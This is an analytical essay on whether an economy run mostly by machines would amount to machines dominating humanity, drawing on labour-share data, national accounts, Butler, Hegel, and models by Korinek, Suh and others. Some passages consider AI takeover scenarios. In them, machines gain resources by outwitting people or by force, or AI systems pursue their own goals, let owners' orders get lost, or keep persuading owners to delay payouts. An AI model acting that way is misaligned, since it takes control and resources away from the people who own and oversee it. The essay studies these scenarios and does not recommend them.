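# Would an economy run mostly by machines mean that machines dominate humanity?

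## The imagined economy and the terms of the question

In an economy run mostly by machines, AI systems and the robots they run would do nearly all the work that anyone would pay for, and most income would be payment for what they do. No such economy exists yet. Some people who think about the long-run effects of AI hold that machines would in effect rule humanity in such an economy, even if no machine had ever disobeyed an order. Others think it would be a very rich human society with unusually good tools.

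### What machines and people would do

The technical condition is near-full automation, in which machines can do almost every task as well and as cheaply as people. In a country that has reached it, machines design, assemble and drive cars, write software, read medical scans, settle insurance claims and keep the books. They also do most of the managing. One system splits a project into jobs, assigns them to other systems and checks the results. A firm with a billion dollars in sales might have no human staff beyond the directors that company law requires.

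People would still have some paid work. They would provide human-intrinsic goods, such as live concerts, which buyers value partly because a person provides them, and hold posts that the law reserves for humans, such as judge or member of parliament. They would presumably also continue to do much of today's unpaid work, such as raising children, without pay.

In the basic version of the case, the law stays as it is. People own the machines, land, patents and shares, either directly or through pension funds and governments, and machines own nothing. Every minister, judge and general is human, and only humans vote. A legislature could let machines hold property, which would alter who ends up with the money, but the puzzle arises without that change.

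### How a country's income is divided

Statisticians measure national income by adding up all the income from a country's production. The labour share is the part that people receive for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits. Economists usually call the rest the capital share and treat it as the income of those who own machines, buildings, land, patents and firms.

The US labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure is preliminary, with a revision due on December 8, and covers only non-farm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product. In the 1950s the share was nearly two-thirds. It hovered around 63% through the late twentieth century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the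 Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics. In total, the share has fallen by about thirteen percentage points in almost eighty years.

Another official measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is slightly lower. It was 49.6% in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to the Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. This measure excludes what self-employed people earn from their own labour, which the Bureau estimates and includes in its own figure.

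Owners of capital do not take the other half, as DiSalvo and York (2026) point out in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*. The two economists, at the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, broke down each dollar of US gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026 roughly as follows.

| Part of gross income | Cents per dollar | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and benefits | 50.4 | Employees |
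| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 | Owners, lenders, landlords and homeowners |
| Income of proprietorships and partnerships | 6.7 | The self-employed, for a mix of work and investment |
| Depreciation | nearly 17 | Nobody: it covers the replacement of worn-out buildings, equipment and software |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 | Governments |
| Corporate income taxes | 2.8 | Governments |

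Once they take out depreciation and taxes, employee pay is 68.3% of what remains, close to the roughly 69% of the late 1940s but below the 75% of the 1970s. They therefore call the talk of a record low misleading, which seems right about the level of labour income. But in their own figures, the part that is clearly capital income also grew from about 13% of net income in the late 1940s to 22.6% in 2026, with more than half of the rise coming after 2000. Much of the early gain was matched by a fall in the income of the self-employed as farming declined.

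The choice of measure hardly matters for the imagined economy, because a labour share of two or three percent would be tiny on any of them. But depreciation could be very large in an economy full of chips and robots, and it is the nearest thing in today's accounts to output that machines use on themselves.

The recent fall is also weak evidence that the machine economy has begun. Liberty Street Economics found that the decline since the pandemic followed the pattern of earlier business cycles and took place within industries, as the declines around the previous two recessions had. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told the Journal that AI could already be contributing, because it does some tasks that highly paid workers used to do. Both explanations could be true, but people's work still brings in about half of US income, even by the lowest of these measures.

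### Two meanings of "machines earn"

None of these figures has an entry for a machine's earnings, and under current rules none could. The international standard for such statistics is the System of National Accounts. In the United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, a draft chapter of its 2025 edition, the parties that can receive income are "institutional units". Such a unit can own assets, take on debts and enter into contracts in its own right, and is legally responsible for its decisions. Only households and legal or social entities, such as corporations, charities and governments, qualify.

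National accounts count AI among the things that units own, not as a unit itself. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for the new edition by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, places AI under computer software, ideally with its own line so that statisticians can tell it from other programs. The Working Group saw that the fit was imperfect, since AI seems to go beyond storing knowledge and to perform tasks that ordinarily need human intelligence. It proposed widening the definition of intellectual property to cover AI, but still classed AI as an asset.

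For example, a firm might pay a bookkeeper $60,000 a year and then replace her with an AI system. While she does the work, statisticians count her pay as labour income. If the firm owns the system, that labour income disappears and the firm's operating surplus (what production leaves after the firm pays its workers and production taxes) rises by $60,000, less the cost of running the system. If the firm rents the system, the fee becomes revenue for the AI company, which uses it to pay its engineers and suppliers and keeps the rest as surplus. The bookkeeping still gets done, and every dollar it brings in belongs to a person or a firm.

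The guidance note gives the real example of Stitch Fix, a clothing service whose software learns what each customer likes from the clothes they return. A human stylist who gets better at her job can ask for a raise, but when software the firm owns improves, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts would have statisticians record the gain as a larger flow of services from the firm's capital.

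"Machines earn most income" can mean that most income is payment for machine services, whoever receives it, or that machines keep the money and decide what to do with it. The first can be true without the second. If machines did the work behind 95% of a country's income but couldn't own property, all of the country's income would still legally belong to people.

Who received it would then matter a great deal. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, a Harvard labour economist asks readers to imagine a robot that can take over their job and earn exactly what they earn. A reader who owns the robot keeps the income and gains the free time. If somebody else owns the same robot, the reader is out of work and the owner collects the pay. The economist fears a new feudalism in which the people who own capital dominate everyone else. Whether the machines themselves could come to dominate everyone,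 including their owners, is a separate question.

A low labour share also does not establish that most income is payment for machine work, even in the weaker sense that leaves the money with human owners. Capital income includes the rent on land and the extra profit that a firm makes because it has no competitors, and neither is payment for work that a machine did. A country could have a very low labour share because a few families owned all the land.

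### Wage level and wage share

A falling share of income is compatible with rising pay. The relation is simple arithmetic, which Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write as

w = λ × (Y/L)

where w is the wage, λ the labour share, Y total output and L the amount of labour. If output per worker grows faster than the labour share shrinks, wages go up.

Under near-full automation, wages could rise even as the labour share of income falls sharply. Suppose a country produces $100,000 per person and pays $60,000 of that in wages, a labour share of 60%. Output per person then rises fiftyfold, to $5 million, while wages per person double to $120,000. People can buy twice as much with their wages, but the labour share has fallen to 2.4%.

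The same thing happens today on a small scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in US business rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, so workers earned more but received a smaller share of output. Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labour share has itself helped wages, because the automation behind it raised output by more than it cut workers' share. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to this effect.

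That estimate assumes that firms compete. Where market power pushes the labour share down, the authors expect wages to fall with it. The estimate also comes from economies in which labour received more than half of income. I would not apply it to one in which labour receives 2.4%, because in their model, for any given amount of capital per worker, wages peak at some labour share above zero and fall as the share drops below that level.

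The wage level determines how well people can live on their work, while the wage share determines how they fare when they bid against those with other income for something in fixed supply. A family whose wages have doubled will probably lose an auction for a seaside house to a bidder whose income has grown fiftyfold. Influence over a government may be scarce in a similar way, which is why arguments about domination tend to depend on the wage share.

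### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to decide, through ownership, office or the vote. In the imagined economy, people have all of it. Effective control is the ability to make outcomes follow one's decisions, with or without the legal right to decide. The description of the economy so far does not specify who has effective control.

Suppose a pension fund owns a robot factory. Its human trustees have the legal right to sell the factory, replace the systems that run it or shut it down. Those systems choose the suppliers, plan production and write the reports the trustees use to judge how the factory is doing. The trustees have effective control if the systems would carry out an order to stop, the trustees could find out whether they had, and the pensioners could bear the loss of income. If any of these conditions fails, the legal right gives the trustees less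 control, even though the fund still owns the factory. Effective control is therefore a matter of degree, unlike legal title, which one usually either has or lacks.

Machines can also do all the work without gaining control, as in a factory where they reliably follow every instruction and the owners remain firmly in charge.

Control of a corporation already differs somewhat between law and practice. The United Nations chapter describes corporations as responsible for their own decisions and yet "ultimately controlled by their shareholders", many of whom never attend a meeting. Corporations can also own property, although they are not human, because law or society recognises them as entities separate from the people behind them. Machines lack that recognition today.

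The distinction also matters for predictions. Jason Draho, an asset allocation strategist at UBS, told the Journal that there are limits to how far the labour share can fall, because at some point "politics start to push back". He may well be right about the next decade, but for an economy run mostly by machines, his prediction assumes that voters can still get a government to act and that the government can still enforce its decisions on the economy.

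### The question

Suppose that machines do nearly all valuable work, that most income is payment for that work, and that people keep their property, offices and votes. Would these facts alone mean that machines dominate humanity? Domination here means illegitimate or unchecked power over another party, whether or not anyone uses it. Philosophers disagree about the details, but on any such account, being productive or rich is not enough for domination.

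Machines might come to dominate people in such an economy by deceiving their owners or seizing weapons, but then the deception or the weapons would explain the domination. The harder claim is that the division of work and income alone would be enough.

The answer affects what people mean by an AI takeover. An economy could reach the state described here through ordinary purchases, contracts and layoffs, all legal and many popular, whereas people usually picture a takeover as a revolt, or at least a crime. If a takeover requires force or lawbreaking, this outcome can never count as one, even if people have lost all effective control. But it counts automatically if a takeover means that machines do most of the work and bring in most of the income, even if they do exactly as people tell them. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about the year 2100 and still give very different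 odds of a takeover because they define it differently.

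## The argument that work and income show who dominates

People who think the division of work and income would be enough to show who dominates usually start by pointing out that a ruler can keep a title long after losing the power that went with it. According to courtiers of the family that replaced the Merovingians, the last Merovingian kings of the Franks, in the eighth century, received ambassadors from the throne but gave the answers that the mayor of the palace, the head of the royal household, had told them to give. They also said that the king had only one estate of his own and otherwise lived on an allowance that depended on the mayor's goodwill.

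On this argument, control of money is better evidence of who rules than titles are. A king who holds every title but lives on an allowance is not the real ruler if someone else controls the money. In an economy run mostly by machines, people might end up in that king's position.

### The argument in premises

The parts of the argument are scattered over two centuries of writing. In its strongest form it runs roughly as follows.

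1. A party can keep its legal titles after losing the power they name, so the law does not settle who dominates whom.
2. Where titles and power may have come apart, the best evidence is who does the work that everybody lives on, who is paid, and whose maintenance and growth the output serves.
3. If one party is far ahead of another on all of these for a long time, and the other could not live without it, the first dominates the second.
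4. In an economy run mostly by machines, machines would be far ahead of people on all of these, and people could not live without them.
5. So machines would dominate people in that economy, even if people kept every title they have now.

The argument does not assume that machines want power, or want anything. It relies heavily on the condition about dependence. Draft horses once did much of the heavy work on farms without ruling any farmer, so doing a large share of the work can't be enough by itself. But people who live entirely on what machines produce can't strike as workers can, because they contribute almost nothing that they could withhold.

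### Butler and the men who tend machines

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He suggested, half in jest, that machines were a new kingdom of life, that they were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were creating their own successors.

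Butler cited the growing number of people serving machines as evidence that machines were coming to dominate humanity. He wrote that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them", and that more were devoting their whole lives to improving them. He expected people to be quite comfortable under this arrangement. They would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would treat them kindly because building, feeding and repairing machines would still require human hands.

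With near-full automation, machines would build and repair other machines, and almost nobody would tend them. By Butler's measure, people would be freer than at any time since the Industrial Revolution. But he expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need them, and that reason would no longer hold. The number of people tending machines is not a very good sign of subservience anyway, since nurses and gardeners are not subservient to the patients and plants they tend.

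Near the end of the letter, Butler gives a better test, which is whether people could give machines up. He calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. The condition about dependence comes from this test. Dependence alone isn't enough to show domination either, since wheat doesn't rule people even though they can't give it up.

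Butler reworked the letter in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that destroyed most of its machines after a scholar argued along these lines. Alan Turing later cited the novel when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control. The novel also includes a reply from a rival scholar, who holds that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On that view, a man with a spade has a longer arm, and whatever the spade does is his own work. This reply is convincing for a spade, but less so for a system that runs a factory unsupervised and in ways its owner couldn't understand.

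### Hegel's bondsman

Butler counted people who worked for machines, but in the imagined economy machines work for people. A defender of the argument must therefore explain how a servant could end up above its master. The classic source for the idea that this can happen is the lord and bondsman passage in G. W. F. Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807).

Two people meet, and each wants the other to recognise him as a free and independent being. They fight, because each must risk his life to prove that he values freedom above staying alive. One gives in and becomes the bondsman, and the other becomes his lord. From then on the bondsman works on things and the lord enjoys them.

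The recognition the lord gains from his victory is worth little, because it comes from someone he does not treat as an equal. He also deals with the world only through the bondsman's labour. The bondsman makes things that last, sees his own thought in them, and discovers that he has a "mind of his own".

A human owner in a machine economy would closely resemble Hegel's lord, consuming what others make and gradually forgetting how to make it. But Hegel's account does not fully support the argument, because the bondsman gains an understanding of himself, not command over the lord. This gain also depends on fear as well as work. Hegel writes that unless a worker has feared for his whole existence, his mind of his own is mere stubbornness, a kind of freedom that stays within bondage. A robot that fears nothing and sees nothing of itself in what it builds would not gain this understanding, however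 much it built.

Hegel also wasn't describing an economy. According to a post on Cambridge University Press's Cambridge Blog, he did not understand capital and labour as lord and bondsman, and he placed slavery in a period before states formed. The part of his account that applies to machines is the lord's dependence on the bondsman, which doesn't require the bondsman to have a mind.

### The observer from another galaxy

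Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, put the argument in modern economic terms in a series of talks in 2018 and 2019. One of them, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), imagines an observer from another galaxy who arrives on Earth, sees humans and machines interacting, and wonders whether the humans control the machines or are controlled by the little black boxes they carry around and constantly check. In an article by the Darden School of Business, where he also taught, Korinek adds that people follow the machines' instructions when they beep and plug them in to feed them when they cry.

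The observer knows nothing about property law and so cannot use ownership of the phone to settle the matter. The thought experiment therefore illustrates the premise about titles well. But Korinek thinks the observer would probably see two kinds of moderately intelligent entity living in symbiosis, each depending on the other, and he does not conclude that the phones are in charge.

The Darden School of Business paper *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* argues that a human-centred outlook keeps people from seeing how much algorithms already influence them. Its main example is Facebook's News Feed, which selects what users read and may have affected how some of them voted. However, the company designed the feed to hold users' attention so that it could sell more advertising. This looks more like one group of people using a machine to influence another than like a machine ruling both.

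An observer who watched for a few weeks could also learn more than Korinek's newcomer does. It would see people switch phones off, leave them in drawers and replace them with newer ones, and it would not see a phone do any of this to a person. This is evidence about effective control, and it doesn't depend on who works, who is paid or who uses the electricity.

### One model for people and machines

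Economists usually treat people as agents who consume, supply labour and have preferences, and machines as objects that receive investment, supply capital services and do what the technology determines. Korinek describes both as entities that supply services to production, behave as if they had goals, and absorb output. Absorption is his word for the output spent on maintaining, improving or multiplying a kind of entity, such as a family's groceries or a data centre's new chips. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", he told Darden, and he regards the economic function as the same.

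The model starts with production, which uses human labour, machine labour and something that nobody can make more of, such as land:

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

Here Y is total output, L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and T is the fixed resource. All output goes to one kind of entity or the other, so human absorption X_h and machine absorption X_m add up to the total:

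X_h + X_m = Y

The number of humans or machines then grows in the next period if they absorb more than their upkeep, shrinks if they absorb less, and stays the same if they absorb just enough to cover it.

Korinek's absorption frontier is the set of combinations of human and machine populations that can last in this way. One end is the largest human population the economy can support, and the other is the largest machine population. He equates a position on the frontier with "command over resources".

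While machines are unproductive, every machine uses up resources that could have supported people, and the human population is largest with no machines at all. Once they are productive enough, the human population is largest with many machines in use. In an earlier talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek works out where the change comes for a simple economy with one good:

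Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of output that goes to the owners of land. If s_h and s_m are the upkeep of one unit of human and machine labour, machines raise the largest possible human population once

(1 − α) × A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

If land earns a third of output, for example, machines have to do more than one and a half times as much work per unit of upkeep as people do. Machines need this advantage because people can live partly on the rent from land, while a machine is worth having only if what it adds to output covers its upkeep.

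At the human end of the frontier, machines absorb exactly their upkeep and people absorb everything else, including all the rent on land. Korinek points out that two different legal arrangements fit this allocation. Humans might own everything, including the machines, or the machines might be "emancipated but broke", owning themselves but earning just enough to keep running. This supports looking past legal ownership, since the law could change completely without affecting how output is divided.

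Korinek's model also gives a reason not to treat the share of output that machines absorb as a sign of who dominates. Suppose land earns a third of output and machines have become so productive that they do nearly all the work. Korinek's equations then imply that machines absorb close to two-thirds of output at the human end of the frontier, which is the allocation that supports the most people. The model measures human success crudely, by the number of people at a fixed standard of living. Still, the arrangement people would choose by that measure can be one in which most output goes to machines.

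### An economy without people

At the machine end of the frontier there are no people. Machines mine the ore, generate the power and make the chips, and all of the output goes into maintaining the machine population. A chip factory needs power, the power plant needs turbines and the turbine maker needs steel, and these needs are demand just as much as a family's need for bread is. Korinek rejects as a fallacy the common objection that such an economy would collapse because nobody would be left to buy anything.

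He therefore calls "an economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" conceivable in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018). The machines in it would not have to be conscious, because absorbing resources doesn't require it. He names several ways an actual economy could move towards this. AI systems could start out with some property, or build it up because they are more productive or more patient than people. They could also gain resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force, and he gives computer viruses as an existing example.

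Korinek also works out when people would survive if machine productivity kept growing. Human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- people stay at the human end of the frontier, which he glosses as machines having no property rights;
- machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into human consumption goods;
- human labour remains essential to something that machines themselves need.

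The condition about property matters most for the argument from work and income. In Korinek's own model, machines can do most of the work without receiving most of what is left after their upkeep. Machines could do 99.9% of the work, and people would still be at the human end of the frontier if they received all of that remainder.

He also does not claim that machines dominate people once they absorb more output than people do. By command over resources he means where output goes, and the machine-only economy has no people in it to dominate. He does discuss power in the second Darden article on his framework, but he derives it from intelligence, saying that machines will exert more power as they become more sophisticated and autonomous. That may be right, but it is a different argument, and it would apply equally to very intelligent machines that earned nothing.

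In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek tried to measure absorption in the US economy. Using the national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, he counted consumption as human absorption, investment as machine absorption and government spending as shared. These were 68%, 18% and 17% of gross domestic product. They add up to more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported.

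He warned that these figures severely understate the machines' share, because firms record most of their AI spending as running costs, which statisticians do not count as investment. The figures also overstate that share in one respect, because investment includes new houses, which people live in. They are too rough to show which share is larger in some future year when the two are close, but they leave little doubt that most US output in 2018 went to people.

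### Three versions of one economy

A small example shows how the argument's three signs work. An economy produces 100 units a year, of which 5 go to human wages, 60 to payment for machine services, and 35 to returns on other capital and land. Machines therefore do about 92% of the paid work, measured by pay (60 out of 65). For simplicity, everything people don't consume goes into maintaining, improving or adding machines.

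In two versions, people own everything. In one they consume 70 and leave 30 for the machines, and in the other they consume 20 and put 80 into machines. In another version, machines own themselves and keep the 60 they earn, while people keep their wages and still own the land and other capital. Each side then spends its income on itself.

| | People own everything and consume 70 | People own everything and put 80 into machines | Machines own themselves |
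|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' share of paid work | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Income that people receive | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Income that machines receive | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Output that people absorb | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Output that machines absorb | 30 | 80 | 60 |

When people consume 70, only work indicates that machines dominate. When people put 80 into machines, work and absorption point to machines, but income still points to people. All three signs point to machines only when machines own themselves. Yet machines absorb less then than when people own them and invest heavily. If absorption measured domination, machines would dominate people more when people owned them than when they owned themselves, which can't be right.

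Output can also be divided in the same way under different legal arrangements. If people owned everything and chose to consume 40, machines would absorb 60, just as they do when they own themselves. An observer who could see only where the output went could not tell the two economies apart.

The 60 units of income could mean the payment for machine work or the money that machines keep. The payment is the same in all three versions, but including it only counts the work a second time. Machines keep money only where they own themselves, which they do not in the basic version of the case, where the law stays as it is. The premise that machines would be far ahead on everything therefore fails in that version.

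A defender of the argument could fairly reply that receiving income, like holding a title, doesn't prove control. A pensioner may legally receive 100 while AI systems decide how much of it to pay out and how much to put back into machines, a bit like the mayor with the king's allowance. But then the argument needs evidence of who decides where the money goes, and the shares of work and income don't show that. The best remaining clue is the 80 units that go into machines.

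### Heavy investment as saving

People often invest in things they own because they expect to get more back later. Suppose the owners who consume only 20 units see output grow by 20% a year as a result. If they continue to consume a fifth of it, their consumption passes 70 units after seven years and keeps rising. Owners who cared about the next few decades might well prefer this to consuming 70 units immediately, and nobody would call them servants of their machines.

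An AI system run only for people's benefit might do the same. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, studies an economy in which a single AI entity owns all the capital. In the paper's basic model, if a nonprofit ran the system this way and people valued consumption next year about 4% less than consumption now, the system would give people 4% of its resources each year and reinvest the rest. With machines worth 100 that produce 20 a year after wear and tear, it would have 120 to allocate. People would get 4.8, and the other 15.2 units of new output, about three-quarters of net output, would go into more machines.

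The share depends heavily on how willing people are to wait. Under an assumption that Korinek and Lockwood consider closer to the evidence, people would receive about 11% of the resources, or roughly 13 units, and only about a third of net output would go into new machines. Neither share would show who was in charge, because the system serves people in both cases.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same framework to much less friendly situations. A few owners might already have everything they want to consume and reinvest their returns. Or AI systems might accumulate resources for their own goals, while people live on whatever the government manages to tax. In the model, such systems differ from the nonprofit one in how much they spend on purposes that do people no good. You can't tell this from the total invested in machines, because a new data centre looks the same whether it is meant to pay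 for pensions in 2060 or to build more data centres forever.

Ordinary companies raise a similar question. Korinek suggests that large technology firms may be an early form of artificial agent, because they use huge resources to maintain and improve themselves while shareholders have little control over them. But a firm that pays no dividend for twenty years may be doing what its shareholders want. To find out, one would have to see whether the shareholders got the money when they wanted it.

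The same goes for the 80 units. If the systems would obey an order from the owners to cut investment to 30 and pay out the other 50, the investment is the owners' saving. But if the order would get lost among the systems meant to carry it out, or the systems would persuade the owners every year to wait another year, the owners are in much the same position as the Merovingian king, although the 80 units look the same in the accounts.

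A defender of the argument could still reply that people who neither work nor earn are less likely to get such an order carried out. This is similar to the gradual disempowerment argument, in which institutions stop serving people they no longer need. On this view, losing work and income could lead people to lose control, but it isn't a sign that machines have already taken it.

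## How human wages shrink as a share of income

The argument from work and income assumes that almost all payment for work would be for work done by machines. Most economists who model automation would agree, provided automation goes far enough. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the labour share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth once automation is sufficiently advanced. But the models use quite different assumptions, and in some of them people keep a stable share of income as long as there are a few tasks that only people can do. The models also differ on whether wages themselves would rise or collapse.

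### Ninety-nine machines for every person

In the simplest model, a machine can do exactly what a person can do, in every job. Output is then

Y = A(K + L)

where L is the number of people working, K is the number of machines, and A is what a worker of either kind produces. No firm would pay more for a person than for an identical machine, so people and machines both earn A. The labour share is

λ = L/(K + L)

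With 99 machines for every person, people earn 1% of the pay for work. Forethought compares this to non-Italians together earning more than Italians. Italians aren't poor as a result, and neither are the people in this model, because the wage is A with or without the machines. If land or minerals also earned part of the country's income, human wages would be less than 1% of the total.

The result holds only if machines are perfect substitutes for people and become far more numerous than people. The second assumption is much easier to accept, because building a robot takes less time than the roughly twenty years needed to raise and train a person.

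### How easily machines replace people

Most of today's machines are not perfect substitutes for people. A bakery with one baker gains less from a second oven than from a second baker. Autor and Kausik allow for this in their estimates by using a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A [b K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K now stands for all kinds of capital, and b is the weight of capital in production, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite.

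In a competitive economy, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and a unit of capital likewise earns what one more unit would add. If w is the wage and R is what a unit of capital earns, this gives

w/R = ((1−b)/b) × (K/L)^(1/σ)

Multiplying both sides by L/K gives labour's total income relative to capital's:

wL/RK = ((1−b)/b) × (K/L)^(1/σ − 1)

If σ is greater than 1, the last exponent is negative, so labour's income shrinks relative to capital's whenever capital per worker grows. If capital per worker grows without limit, the labour share tends to zero. Extra capital makes workers scarcer and raises their wages, but wages rise proportionally less than capital per worker because firms can easily replace workers. If σ is below 1, wages rise fast enough for the labour share to tend to 100%. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays constant.

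Suppose labour starts with 60% of income and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls to 13%, although wages rise to 4.6 times their old level. If capital per worker grows ten-thousandfold, the share falls to 1.5% and wages rise to about 41 times the old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same hundredfold growth instead raises the labour share to more than 99%.

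Published estimates of the elasticity mostly range from 0.5 to 1.5, according to Autor and Kausik, whose own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. Taken literally, both of their figures mean that adding capital would raise the labour share. But they come from decades when machines couldn't do most jobs, so they measure how well equipment such as lathes and delivery vans could replace workers. Automation changes what machines can do, which is a rise in b rather than K, and the formula doesn't include how b changes.

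### Automating one task at a time

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain this by splitting jobs into very small tasks. An economist's teaching tasks, for example, include preparing slides, understanding a student's question and grading problem sets. Tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines at any moment can do every task below a certain level of complexity and none above it. Φ is the fraction of tasks that are automated.

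People can do every task, and in an automated task one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour. The tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of some is of limited use without doing more of the others, as when a restaurant hires more cooks but no more waiters.

While labour is scarce, people do only what machines can't. Machines spread over the automated tasks, with K/Φ units of capital on each, and people spread over the rest, with L/(1−Φ) units of labour on each. Wages are higher than the return to capital because the human tasks get less attention. As Φ rises, capital has to cover more tasks while people crowd into fewer, until every task gets the same amount:

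K/Φ = L/(1−Φ), or Φ = K/(K + L)

At this threshold, an extra person adds no more to output than an extra machine. Beyond it, some people work alongside machines on automated tasks, output is once again A(K + L), and each person and each machine earns A. People and machines are then perfect substitutes at the margin, even though machines still can't do every task.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, so the threshold is at 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, which makes them strong complements. Their equations give these figures, with A set to 1:

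| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | over 99% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the threshold, back to where they would be with no machines. Output grows the whole time. Wages nearly triple as automation rises from 50% to 82% of tasks, so strong wage growth in a heavily automated economy would be poor evidence about future wages.

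The threshold does not depend on the elasticity between tasks. Strong complementarity keeps the labour share high for longer, but it does not prevent the collapse once machines can do enough of the tasks. Low estimates of the elasticity are therefore less reassuring than they look. The threshold does depend on the amount of capital, which stays at ten units throughout the example. With a hundred units, it would be at 99% of tasks.

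### The race between automation and capital

Because more capital raises the threshold, Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. The outcome depends heavily on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" suggests that the complexity of human tasks might have an upper limit, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If so, machines eventually perform 100% of tasks. Wages stay above A only while the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L), which is always less than 1, so they fall to A however much people save. In the simulation where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

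If complexity has no limit, there are always some tasks left for people. Korinek and Suh assume that the fraction left shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With the values they choose, including an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, capital and output can grow by 18% a year in the long run, and what happens to workers depends on the speed of automation:

- Below 9% a year, wages keep pace with output and the labour share settles at a positive level.
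- Between 9% and 18%, wages grow forever but more slowly than output, so the labour share tends to zero.
- Above 18%, wages fall to A and stay there, and the labour share again tends to zero.

In the middle range, Korinek and Suh's formulas have wages growing more slowly than output, so the labour share falls. If wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, for example, the labour share halves about every twelve years. (Korinek and Suh write that the labour share tends to one in this range, which looks like a slip.)

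Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, found a similar threshold in a model where people also choose how many hours to work. Capital dominance is their term for national income flowing entirely to the owners of capital, and it is about income, not about who rules. In the November 2024 draft, it is the only possible long-run outcome if

θ/(1−σ) > A_K − δ − ρ

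Here θ is the yearly rate at which the remaining human tasks disappear and σ is the elasticity between tasks. A_K is what a unit of capital would produce under full automation, δ is the yearly cost of wear and of holding capital, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is how fast wages must grow for labour to keep its share as its tasks disappear. The right side is the fastest wage growth that capital accumulation can sustain.

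Bond and Kremens estimate that the right side is at least 4.79% for the United States. For the left side, they use a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would disrupt about 5% of gross domestic product over ten years. Labour receives about 60% of income, so this is about a twelfth of the work people are paid to do, and θ is about 0.9% a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the left side is about 1.8%, well short of capital dominance.

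That conclusion is reasonable for the pace of automation Acemoglu expected in 2024, but near-full automation within a few decades would require a much faster pace. With the same elasticity, the threshold for θ is at least 2.4% a year, or about a fifth of the remaining human tasks each decade. The threshold could be higher, because 4.79% is only a lower bound. A country that automated 90% of its human tasks in twenty years would have a θ of 11.5% a year.

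Labour's share of income could stabilise at a low level. Bond and Kremens calculate that it would settle at no less than about 8.5% or 18%, depending on the elasticity between tasks. In their model, workers gradually work less as they get richer, which makes labour scarcer and helps it keep its share. Workers' consumption also grows without limit even under capital dominance, though more slowly than capital owners' consumption.

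The stable share depends on the assumption in Bond and Kremens's model that the automated fraction of tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, so people always have something to do that machines can't. If machines ever became able to do every task, the economy would be in Korinek and Suh's case of limited complexity, and slow automation would only have delayed the fall in wages' share of income.

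Whether labour's share of income goes to zero may also depend on how fast machines wear out, an issue Albrecht (2026) mentions in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* The effect depends on the model. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, rapid wear slows the growth in the number of machines, which protects labour's share. But if some tasks always need people, rapid wear makes it harder for capital to keep up with automation, and labour is more likely to lose its share.

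### What it costs to replicate a worker

Korinek and Suh treat a unit of capital as equally good at every task it can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, lets the amount of computation required vary from task to task. Restrepo assumes that AI systems become able to do all valuable work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

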